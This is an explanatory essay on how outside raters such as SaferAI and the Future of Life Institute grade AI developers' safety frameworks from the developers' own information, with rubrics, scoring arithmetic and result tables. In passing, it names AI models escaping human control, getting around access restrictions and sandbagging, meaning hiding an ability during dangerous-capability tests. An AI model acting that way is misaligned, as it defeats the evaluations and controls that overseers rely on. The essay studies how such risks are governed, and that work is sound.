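# Rating AI developers' safety frameworks on the developers' own information

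## What these ratings are and what the rater gets to see

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable AI models. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. Most frameworks deal with catastrophes, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or one that escapes human control. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), an early proposal for grading these policies, sets the threshold for a catastrophe at 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic costs, with the caveat that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

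Several outside groups now grade developers' safety frameworks, using letters or percentages. Most rely on what the developer has written or on its answers to questions, and inspect nothing themselves. How much a reader can learn from a grade depends on exactly what the group graded and what it could see.

### What a framework contains and who publishes one

The core of a framework is a conditional commitment. The developer names a capability that would make a model dangerous, promises to test whether a model has it, and specifies the safeguards required if it does. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's version for biology and chemistry. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk.

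Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, divide a framework's contents into four parts. Under risk identification, the developer explains which dangers it looks for and how they might lead to harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the developer will accept, and the thresholds and measurements that put this into practice. Risk treatment covers security against model theft, limits on what users can get out of the model, and evidence that these measures work. Governance covers who makes decisions, who checks them and what the public learns about them.

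Not every framework has all of this. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, counted how many of twelve frameworks contain each of nine common elements. All twelve contain safeguards on deployment, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates, and eleven cover theft of the model. Only nine set capability thresholds. Eight include conditions for halting development, and seven commit the developer to tests that try to draw out everything a model can do. These counts show little more than whether an element is present. METR includes xAI among the nine with thresholds, for example, though the passage it quotes describes thresholds that xAI "may utilize". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that frameworks also differ in how often the developer must test and in whether the last resort is to pause or to delete the model.

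METR proposed the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish their own, and four more joined later. Twelve have published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. The count was still twelve in September 2026, when Zhu (2026) collected every public version in *Silent Revision*. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six other signatories without a framework as of December 2025, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed. A rating of published frameworks therefore leaves out some well-known developers.

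Publishing a framework was voluntary at first and is now partly required by law. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must give a framework to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The law also requires them to assess catastrophic risks and publish transparency reports, according to *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. Developers can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear.

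Because of these laws, a developer may now have two documents that could count as its framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its framework under California law and the public summary of the one it must have under the EU code. But OpenAI (2026) describes the older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise has a Frontier Compliance Framework beside its Responsible Scaling Policy. The rater has to pick one document, and then a version of it. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from February 2026 or later. Stelling and colleagues graded version 2.2, from May 2025, so their score for Anthropic does not reflect later changes.

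### Promise, practice and effect

Suppose a developer promises to test each new model for dangerous capabilities before its own staff start using it. A developer can copy similar language from a template, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). The template lists steps to take "before internally deploying" a model that can do serious AI research: restrict and monitor what the model can access, test whether it can get around the restrictions, and obtain approval from a governance board and a third party. California's law also calls for frameworks to cover internal use. The promise is a good test case because hardly anyone outside the company can see the model at that stage.

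A rating may assess the promise itself, including whether it appears in the text, whether it covers every model or only the largest, whether it names the tests, and whether it specifies any consequence of a bad result. It may also assess how firm the wording is. Stelling and colleagues score "we may consider" lower than "we will" because they think a framework should set practices before the risk arrives, when others can still scrutinise them. A careful reader can settle most of these questions from the document.

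Nobody can tell from the text alone whether the developer keeps the promise. Somebody has to establish, from dated records or people who were there, that the tests took place on the model in question before the first day of internal use. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard of nine companies, advises OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use "rather than after". That advice is about when the work is done, and OpenAI could need it even if its commitment were very well drafted.

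Effect is whether testing before internal use, done faithfully and on time, keeps the risk low. It may not, because the developer might set the threshold so high that a dangerous model passes, or the testers might fail to draw out what the model can do. A capable model might also hide an ability during the test, which researchers call sandbagging. A complete set of test logs would prove that the developer did the testing, but it wouldn't rule out any of these problems.

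The three do not always match. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI, which released its model Grok 4 without a model card (the document in which developers usually report test results) after committing in its framework to share evaluation results. They also mention that in 2022 Anthropic described open-ended searches for unexpected dangers. If the current framework has no such commitment, a rater cannot tell whether this was a lasting practice or an experiment that Anthropic dropped. Stelling and colleagues' own scale measures whether a commitment is present, so a company can score well for promising an outside audit and then choose an auditor without the expertise or independence to do it properly.

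*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* defines effectiveness as the degree to which a framework "would, if adhered to, keep risks to an acceptable level", and treats adherence under a separate heading. From the framework's text, a reader can estimate what testing before internal use would achieve if the developer did it faithfully, but needs other evidence to tell whether the developer does.

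### What the developer supplies and who can contradict it

Self-supplied information is everything, public or private, that comes from the developer being rated. The main kinds are frameworks, model reports, questionnaire answers and confidential files. For each, it is useful to ask who could show that it was wrong.

Anyone can check a rater's claim about a framework's wording, and anyone who has kept the previous version can also check the developer's account of its revisions. Zhu compared consecutive versions and found that readers who relied on the developer's account would have missed 30% of the material changes entirely, or 64% if changes that the account only partly identified are included. The exact percentages deserve some caution because a language model did the first pass of the coding and no second person coded independently of Zhu, but the texts are public and others can repeat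 the comparison. The public can't check a developer's conduct this way. If the framework promises testing before internal use and the testing never happens, the people who know are employees, perhaps a contractor, and any regulator with the power to demand records.

Model reports, which overlap with system cards or model cards, describe the tests, results and safeguards for one model. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that signatories must give such reports to the AI Office by the time they release a model. Once a model is public, outside researchers can run their own tests and publish different numbers, so model reports are the easiest to contest of all the material on a developer's actual work. Outside testing is less useful for checking the promise about internal use. Staff may have been using the model for a while before outsiders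 get it, and a result obtained after release cannot show whether an earlier test took place. Only staff, or an outside tester whom the developer let in early, could dispute the date of that test.

Questionnaires can cover matters that developers do not normally publish. The Future of Life Institute sent companies 35 questions on subjects that included internal deployment and outside testing before release, and five of the nine companies replied. It publishes the replies in full, so an employee or outside tester who knows that an answer is wrong can dispute it. But the institute says it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Current and former staff are the most likely people to correct a false answer, so the sixteen survey questions on whistleblowing policies have some bearing on how far to trust the rest.

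A rater could answer the question about timing directly from confidential files, such as test logs, internal risk assessments and incident records. These files are also the hardest evidence for the public to dispute, because readers of the rating never see them and the developer usually chooses which ones to hand over. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows how a rater can deal with part of this problem. METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with the companies' participation, and declared that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. A reader who trusts METR can therefore treat the public version as a fair guide to METR's reasons, but the declaration cannot cover files that a company never showed METR.

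Few ratings rely only on information from the developers themselves. The Future of Life Institute also uses press reports, results from outside benchmarks and assessments by independent researchers, and it credits journalists with exposing practices that companies had not disclosed. Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, instead narrowed their sources. SaferAI's first edition, in 2024, drew on all public documents, but the later one uses only the frameworks, partly because large companies publish more and a wider search might favour them. There is plenty of outside evidence on how released models behave but much less on what happens inside a company before release, so even an index that uses outside sources will rely heavily on the developer's word about testing before internal use.

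### Desk reviews, audits and who asked for the rating

A desk review is an assessment made from documents and answers, with no inspection, testing or site visit. In SaferAI's grading, for example, four researchers scored or reviewed more than 100 pages of framework text against a rubric, which lists criteria and describes what earns each score.

In an audit, the assessor gathers its own evidence, including non-public evidence, to check claims against criteria. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* proposes audits as one way to apply its criteria, and specifies access to confidential information and key personnel. An assessor who only reads confidential files selected by the developer, and checks them against nothing else, is doing a desk review, not an audit.

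Assurance is the confidence that an independent assessor's conclusion gives readers, and it depends on the evidence behind that conclusion. Professional standards recognise two levels, reasonable and limited. Stelling and colleagues also use the word to mean a developer's own positive evidence that its model is safe.

A rating is solicited if the rated party asked for it, and unsolicited otherwise. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute chose which companies to grade by their own rules, so their ratings are unsolicited, even where companies answered questions. Whether a rating is solicited doesn't determine how much information the rater gets. A company that commissions a rating may open its records or send only a few documents, and an unsolicited rater sometimes gets substantial answers.

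### Four positions on what to do with unverified information

People who accept everything above can still disagree about whether to publish a grade, and what sort. There are four main positions:

1. Grade the published text, because it is the commitment to which regulators and the public can hold a developer, and anyone can check the grading against it.
2. Publish scorecards that compare companies, because developers care about their reputations and a poor mark may push them to disclose more and behave better, even if the mark is imprecise.
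3. Issue an opinion on the material supplied, with a plain statement of what the rater saw, what it did not check and what the opinion therefore does not cover.
4. Give no grade until someone with access has checked whether the developer does what it claims, because a grade without that check lends the claims a credibility they have not earned.

They disagree on three questions. The first is whether self-supplied information is reliable enough to grade, given that the developer has an interest in the result and outsiders can contradict only some of the information. The second is how much of a grade comes from the framework and how much from the rater's choice of criteria, weights and judgement calls. The third is whether readers heed a disclaimer, which states what the rater did not check and how people should not use the rating, or remember only the grade.

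## The case for grading the published framework

People who favour grading the text start from the fact that a framework is a public commitment. The company chose the words and published them under its own name, and it can expect regulators, investors and journalists to quote them back to it. A grader can work from the document without confidential files or the company's cooperation, and anyone who thinks the grade is unfair can check it against the same document.

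Supporters of grading the published framework make a fairly narrow claim, that a reader can judge from the text whether the commitments are complete and specific enough for somebody to tell later if the company had broken one. A grade of the text doesn't show whether the company actually keeps them.

On this view, vagueness in a framework is also a finding. Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argue in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* that graders should penalise unclear writing, because two careful readers of an imprecise framework can come away with different ideas of what the company has promised, and neither can work out whether it would be enough. By their standard, the description should be full enough for a third party to implement the framework independently, much as a scientist should be able to repeat a published experiment. Suppose a company promises to test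 its models at appropriate points in development. That may or may not include a test before its own staff start using a model. A grader can mark the sentence down without knowing what the company does, because the sentence is all that outsiders can hold the company to.

All this assumes that frameworks exist to make companies accountable to outsiders. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company may also use its framework to develop its own risk management as it learns. Loose wording may be appropriate for that purpose, and some argue that rigid commitments can distort a company's assessment of risk. But the EU code and California's SB 53 both treat frameworks as something outsiders can hold a company to, so the case for grading the text is stronger now than when frameworks were purely voluntary.

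### A rubric with seven criteria

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung wrote their rubric at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, when only four companies had published frameworks. They hoped that grading would expose shortcomings while companies could still fix them, and that it would give regulators practice at grading frameworks, which they might soon have to do. They also worried about "safety washing", where a company overstates how good its framework is and most of the public lacks the expertise to tell.

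The rubric has seven criteria in three categories. Each criterion has two to four indicators, 21 in all, which graders use as prompts.

| Category | Criterion | What graders look for |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | A clear causal path from the measures to acceptable risk, evidence for it, and agreement among experts |
| Effectiveness | Robustness | Safety margins, overlapping methods, stress tests and regular revision |
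| Adherence | Feasibility | Commitments that are not too difficult for the company, given its skills and resources |
| Adherence | Compliance | Clear responsibility, incentives for staff to comply, monitoring and oversight |
| Adherence | Empowerment | Resources and autonomy for the people who implement the framework |
| Assurance | Transparency | Clear and comprehensive commitments, with reasons |
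| Assurance | External scrutiny | Expert review of the framework and outside audits of its implementation |

Graders give the framework a grade from A to F on each criterion. An A means the framework fully satisfies the criterion and any further improvement would be marginal. A B means there are minor areas for improvement. A C means the framework covers the core aspects but has notable gaps, and a D means it satisfies the criterion only in part and has major gaps. Graders give an E when the weaknesses are serious enough to call the framework's overall quality into question, and an F when almost every part needs work. They also have to consider whether the company's effort is proportionate to the stakes, and a C means it falls just short. Effort is hard to judge from a document, since a company may put a lot of work into safety and very little into writing it up.

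There are three suggested ways to apply the rubric. In a survey, independent experts, ideally more than 20, grade each criterion, and someone reports the averages. This is the cheapest method, but a fixed questionnaire allows little discussion. A Delphi study begins with the same survey, then shows participants each other's anonymised reasons, brings them together in a workshop and lets them change their grades. The discussion may improve the grades, but participants may also defer to the most prominent expert instead of following the best argument. In an audit, the graders have inside access and might watch safety tests at the developer's offices. Audits take longer, probably cost more, and depend on the company's full cooperation.

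Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung think audits are particularly useful for assessing credibility, feasibility, compliance and empowerment, which are four of the seven criteria and include all three under adherence. A reader with only the published text can grade transparency well and see which forms of outside scrutiny the company has promised, but will struggle to find out whether the safety team has enough money or whether the product team can overrule it. So the rubric only partly supports the case for grading the published text.

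The paper acknowledges several limitations. Graders can use the criteria to show a company what to improve but not how, because the paper contains no sample commitments. Concepts such as robustness are hard to measure, which can lead to inconsistent scores. Few people have the expertise to apply the criteria credibly. The list of criteria is probably incomplete, and neighbouring grades are difficult to tell apart, especially in the middle of the scale.

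The last limitation is that the rubric gives all seven criteria equal weight. A framework with F's for credibility and robustness and A's for the other five would still be a bad framework. This is partly why the rubric's authors advise against a single overall grade. They suspect that readers will average the grades in their heads anyway, so they offer a possible formula that multiplies weighted scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance. Multiplying makes it hard for a company to offset a terrible score in one category with good scores in the others. However, the weights don't affect how companies compare, because they multiply every company's result by the same constant.

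### From a quotation to a percentage

SaferAI went further than the rubric by grading real companies, using many narrow criteria and one overall number. Its earlier ratings were out of 5, and *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a post explaining them, placed every company far below the "strong" range, which is above 4. Stelling and colleagues score companies in percentages in a study first published in December 2025 and later revised.

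Stelling and colleagues derived their 65 criteria from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, which adapts established practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation to AI. Three people worked on both, so SaferAI is grading companies largely against its own account of good risk management. They call the benchmark aspirational and expect low scores because the older industries have had decades to develop their methods, so a score of 34% doesn't mean what it would on an exam.

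Risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance each count for a quarter of the total. Within each dimension, SaferAI weights the criteria by how important it thinks they are. In governance, for example, decision-making counts for 25% and transparency for 5%.

SaferAI scores twelve companies on 65 criteria, which makes 780 scores. For each, a researcher finds the relevant passages in the company's framework, compares them with a checklist and picks one of seven levels. A company gets 0 if it does not mention the subject, 10 if it barely acknowledges it, 25 for partial treatment, 50 for moderate, 75 for good, 90 for excellent and 100 for exemplary. One researcher did the first scoring for three of the dimensions and another did it for governance, then two more reviewed all the scores for consistency. For every score, SaferAI publishes the quotations,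 its reasoning and suggested improvements, more than 100,000 words in total, so a company that disputes a score can find the exact sentence at issue.

One criterion requires a company to define its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept, at least in words for every area of risk. Meta scores 75 because it describes the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area. xAI scores 50 because it gives a figure for misuse, more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but sets no tolerance for loss of control. Google DeepMind scores 10 for referring to "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms. The criterion makes up about 2.3% of the total, so the 65-point difference between Meta and Google DeepMind is worth about 1.5 points overall.

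The score for deployment measures, meaning safeguards against misuse of a released model, takes a little more arithmetic. A precise definition of the measures counts for 60%, and evidence that they are sufficient counts for 40%. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all score 50 for definition and 25 for evidence:

0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 25 = 30 + 10 = 40

SaferAI also scores the company's process for having outsiders verify the measures. If that score is higher than the weighted sum, it replaces the sum, on the reasoning that outside checks can provide accountability even where public commitments are weak. To replace the 40, a company would need a verification score of at least 50, the lowest level above 40 on the seven-level scale. The highest verification scores are 25, for OpenAI and G42.

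Deployment measures make up 35% of the mitigation score, mitigation makes up half of the risk treatment score, and risk treatment makes up a quarter of the overall score. The score of 40 for deployment measures therefore adds 1.75 points to a company's overall score.

### What the twelve companies scored

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
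| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 24% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 22% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
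| Naver | 10% | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |

The detailed results in the study's appendix give five companies, including Anthropic and Meta, totals one point higher than these headline scores, so a one-point difference means little.

No company reaches 50% in any dimension, and all twelve share some gaps. None scores above 10% for a process to discover kinds of risk it has not already listed. None states its risk tolerance as a severity multiplied by a probability, and none promises to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference. Measures against loss of control have a median score of 6%, largely because companies describe research they intend to do instead of safeguards they will apply. These findings are more useful than the totals because anyone can confirm that a promise is missing by reading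 the twelve documents, whereas the totals also depend on SaferAI's weights.

Stelling and colleagues also calculate what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found for every criterion. They give this "peer ceiling" as 51% in their results and conclusion but as 54% in their abstract. The discrepancy comes entirely from risk analysis and evaluation, where the ceiling is 28% in one place and 39% in another. Combining the best individual scores in the appendix with the published weights gives about 39%, so 54% is the better figure. The 28% appears to be the highest score any one company achieved in that dimension. Either way, the ceiling is about three times the median of 18%.

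### What a company can gain by redrafting

SaferAI takes the ceiling as evidence that companies could make much stronger commitments, since some competitor has already made each of them. But a company at the median could also triple its score by copying the best passage for each criterion, without changing anything its staff do. Stelling and colleagues say that closing the gap could substantially improve safety, assuming that better frameworks correlate with lower risk. They do not test that assumption, and they leave the link between written commitments and actual practice for future work.

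One criterion, for example, is how often a developer repeats its capability tests. OpenAI scores 0 because its framework sets no schedule, while Naver scores 90 for promising a test every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. If OpenAI added Naver's sentence to its framework and also scored 90, its total would rise by just over one point. That gain would reflect better documentation if OpenAI already tests that often, but otherwise OpenAI would have committed itself to a schedule that outsiders could later hold it to.

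That second possibility is the best answer to the worry about redrafting, because the grade is working as intended when a company gains points by making firmer commitments. A specific promise is risky to make, particularly in California, where the law allows a developer to be fined for violating its own framework. That law gives company lawyers a reason to write "may" instead of "will", and a grader who marks "may" down gives them a reason to write "will". Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may expose companies to legal liability, and think this is what frameworks are for.

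This answer does not cover every criterion. SaferAI gives credit for a strong "tone from the top", for instance, and a company can earn that credit with language showing that it takes the risks seriously. xAI gets 50 on this criterion, partly for writing that it "seriously considers safety and security". That statement commits xAI to nothing, so no one could ever show that xAI had broken it. The criterion is worth less than 1% of the total and has little effect on the grade, but it shows that a rubric can reward a company for such statements.

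Specific promises may also be easier to make for companies that do not expect to act on them soon. For 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest score belongs to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta, which SaferAI treats as the leading developers. The leaders may have something to learn from the rest, but Stelling and colleagues also suggest that companies with weaker models face less pressure to carry out what they write. SaferAI discloses that it helped G42, which came third, with its framework. G42 still finished well behind Anthropic and OpenAI, but knowing what the grader looks for is presumably an advantage.

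Redrafting can also lower a score, and grading the text works well in these cases. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside teams test its safeguards. By August it had replaced this commitment with a statement that it "may" give outside teams unredacted versions of its publications, and several of its scores fell. Google DeepMind's score for risk thresholds also fell when it revised its framework. It had defined one threshold for AI research as substantial acceleration, for example a doubling, relative to the rates of 2020 to 2024, and it changed this to substantial acceleration "from historical rates". Neither company clearly justified its changes. Outsiders cannot tell whether either company also changed its practices, but they now have less to check, and the lower scores reflect this.

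### Google DeepMind's objection

Google DeepMind objected in 2025 that outside ratings, including SaferAI's, left out much of its safety work. That is an accurate description of what Stelling and colleagues did, since they graded only frameworks and gave the company no credit for its safety research or for the tests it reports when it releases a model. Raters who count such work tend to place Google DeepMind above Meta, whereas SaferAI puts it one point below.

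Stelling and colleagues do not answer the company directly, but they explain that they read only frameworks because they preferred a more rigorous comparison to a broader one. They say a wider search would give large companies an advantage. They also point out that a framework is a formal commitment to keep doing something, while a research paper or model card may describe what a company did once. Model cards also vary so much in detail, even within one company, that the researchers did not think they could score them consistently.

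They concede that a company with strong internal practices and a thin framework may score too low. They argue, however, that they chose practices companies ought to document publicly, so a low score means the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management.

Google DeepMind's revisions are a good test of this defence. Version 2.0 of its framework named three councils that would oversee it. Version 3.0 refers only to an "appropriate governance function", and SaferAI lowered the company's score on whether it has a committee that advises management on risk. The councils may well still exist and do what they did before, so the lower score could be misleading as a measure of how well Google DeepMind manages risk. But it is right as a measure of what the company has promised the public, because the company no longer says which body is responsible.

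The reply therefore works as long as SaferAI presents its scores as grades of documents, which it does not always do. In its post on the earlier ratings, SaferAI describes them as an assessment of how well developers implement risk management. Stelling and colleagues are more careful, listing as a limitation that they assess whether commitments are present, not whether they are good. But on their scale, a 75 means that "implementation appears thorough", and a 90 means that it appears complete and mature. No one can learn that from a framework alone, so Google DeepMind's complaint is fair on this point.

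## The case for public scorecards as pressure on developers

A grader who reads only frameworks will miss much of what a company does, as Google DeepMind complained. People who publish scorecards look at far more than the framework, and they want their grades to push companies to disclose more and to compete on safety as they already compete on capability. On this view, a rough grade is worth publishing as long as companies dislike a low one enough to do something about it.

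Competition may reward AI companies for putting profit ahead of safety. The Future of Life Institute hopes the visible, comparable grades in its AI Safety Index will counterbalance this incentive. A head of safety who wants money for outside testing can presumably get it more easily if a rival has just scored higher for such testing.

For public scorecards to put useful pressure on developers, it is more important that they reflect whether a company's safety practices are improving than that they get its exact grade right. Giving a company a C instead of a C+ matters little if it can expect a better grade in the next edition once it starts testing models before its staff use them. But the company has much less reason to start testing if redrafting its framework would raise its grade just as much.

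### How the AI Safety Index works

The Summer 2026 edition is the fourth since November 2024 and covers nine companies: Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. The Future of Life Institute chose them using a public ranking of models on 11 April, evidence that they were still investing in frontier systems, and a rule that North America, Europe and Asia each have at least one company. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten on that date, but the institute kept it for one more edition.

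The institute collects evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. It kept 35 from the previous edition and added two, on serious incidents and military use.

| Domain | Indicators | What they cover | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release, bug bounties | Companies' model reports and questionnaire answers |
| Current Harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarking, serious incidents, military use | Outside benchmarks and press reports, plus company policies |
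| Safety Frameworks | 4 | SaferAI's four parts of a framework | The companies' published frameworks |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans for controlling very capable AI, internal monitoring, safety research | Companies' plans and research, and an outside tracker of that research |
| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Legal structure, whistleblowing policy and track record | Company policies, questionnaire answers and press reports |
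| Information Sharing | 10 | Published system prompts, voluntary codes, incident reporting, lobbying | Mostly the public record of what a company has published, signed or opposed |

The institute emailed its questionnaire to the companies on 20 April. (The questionnaire has 34 questions, though the institute's description of its method gives the number as 35.) This year's version includes new wording on companies' financial and governance ties to the outside testers they use. Staff then put the answers and the public material into grading sheets, one for each domain, with a summary of the relevant law in China, the EU and some US states. They included Chinese law because companies in China work under binding rules and publish few voluntary commitments, so a reviewer used to American practice might underrate them. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June and sent the sheets out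 the same day, so the grades don't reflect anything later.

Seven volunteers did the grading. Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj and Yi Zeng are AI researchers at universities, Robert Trager directs an AI governance initiative at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur runs Encode, a youth-led advocacy group. Axios cautioned in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns.

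Each reviewer gives every company a letter grade in each domain that matches the reviewer's expertise. The sheets define each letter. In Current Harms, for example, a B means rare, moderate failures and a D means frequent ones. But the institute sets no weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer may give the most weight to benchmarks and another to lawsuits. The institute publishes the averages and keeps individual grades confidential.

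The institute converts letter grades to numbers on the scale American universities use, where an A is 4.0, an A- is 3.7, a B+ is 3.3 and so on down to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades to get each domain score, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. The framework therefore makes up one sixth of the overall grade, the same share as Current Harms, which has more than twice as many indicators.

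The institute then converts the overall score back to a letter. The published results fit a rule that a score must reach a letter's value to earn it. Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+ because a B- starts at 2.7, and xAI's 0.65 is an F because a D- starts at 0.7. OpenAI's 2.28 is just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. The institute's table gives OpenAI a C and marks this as a fall from the previous edition, but the report's text calls it a C+. Scoring about 0.12 higher in a single domain, less than half the distance between neighbouring letters, would have earned OpenAI the C+.

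| Company | Overall | Score | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing | Answered questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | Yes |
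| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- | No |

The order is the institute's own, and at least one news account, on NDTV, swapped Z.ai and DeepSeek.

### Where the evidence comes from

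Companies have the least control over the evidence in the Current Harms domain, where outside groups run the benchmarks and courts and journalists reveal most of the incidents. Meta gets a D- there, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each get a C-, but Meta equals or beats both in every other domain, where more of the evidence is its own. Reviewers marked Meta down for its record on children's safety, including a $375 million jury finding. One shouldn't read too much into this difference, because Current Harms measures different things from the other domains and the English-language press probably watches Meta more closely than Z.ai.

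In Risk Assessment, the institute aims to judge what companies have done instead of what they have promised, but reviewers mostly learn what a company has done from the company itself. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing fitted into its testing before internal use. It reported that the outside testers finished only after its staff had been using the model widely for some time, and the institute criticised this. The other companies may do better or worse, but they didn't disclose their practice, so nobody could criticise it. OpenAI still leads the domain, so its disclosure doesn't seem to have hurt it much.

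Reviewers can give outside evidence more weight than a company's own account, as they did with Meta under Governance & Accountability. They thought its whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and for other cases of suppressing dissent. They could do this only because the disputes had become public.

Information Sharing is the easiest domain to check, since anyone can see whether a company has published its system prompt (the standing instructions it gives a model) or signed the EU code. But even this domain includes some information supplied by the companies themselves. The institute records Anthropic's framework as "substantially implemented" based on the company's own questionnaire answer. It describes Meta's the same way, and lists OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's as "implementation in progress". These entries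 might reflect real differences in practice, or only how confidently each company answered the questionnaire.

Another indicator in this domain is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until it is safe and has public support. A careful developer might reasonably disagree with the institute on this policy question, so the pressure to score well is partly pressure to agree with the institute.

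### Companies that stayed silent

Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the questionnaire. Alibaba Cloud received a D- and the other three received F's. xAI had taken part in the previous edition.

Silence has one direct cost, because answering the questionnaire is itself one of the ten indicators in Information Sharing. The institute sets no fixed penalty, but a rough calculation is possible. If a reviewer weighted the ten indicators equally, and a full answer earned an A on this one, answering would add about 0.07 to the overall score:

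4.0 ÷ 10 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.07

That is very little, though it happens to be slightly more than the 0.05 xAI needed to avoid an F.

The indirect penalty for saying nothing is harder to estimate. Reviewers must then rely on what the company has published elsewhere, and they disagreed about how to interpret missing information. On governance, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that there were also no reports of whistleblowers or retaliation at these companies. All three received F's. The institute concedes that it is difficult to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice when companies control what they disclose.

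Answering the survey doesn't guarantee a better result. Z.ai answered and scored 0.88, almost the same as the 0.87 for Alibaba Cloud, which didn't answer. Z.ai also got a lower grade in governance, an F compared with Alibaba Cloud's D-. A company can also count as having answered without answering every question. Z.ai and Google DeepMind both reported that their whistleblowing arrangements hadn't changed since last year, an option that let them skip the rest of the 16 questions on that subject.

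Supporters of scorecards can defend lowering a company's grade for not disclosing information, since the company can raise the grade by disclosing more, which is what the scorecard is meant to encourage. But a company could get an F either because its practices are dangerous or because it has decent practices and no interest in filling out forms, so readers can't tell from the grade how safe the company is.

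### Two narrower scorecards

An earlier group of raters tried the same kind of pressure with a much simpler method. In October 2023, just before its AI Safety Summit, the UK government published 42 good practices for frontier AI companies, and six companies published their safety policies on the same day at its request. In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, published by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues scored the policies against the practices, hoping to encourage a "race to the top".

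Fifteen people did the scoring, and at least two people assigned or checked each score. A company got 2 points for a practice it met, 1 for a practice it might have met and 0 for one it failed to meet, so the maximum across the 42 practices was 84. An A required at least 90%, grades B to E each covered the next ten points down, and anything under 50% was an F.

| Company | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
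| Anthropic | 82% | B |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | C |
| Microsoft | 75% | C |
| OpenAI | 74% | C |
| Amazon | 58% | E |
| Meta | 48% | F |

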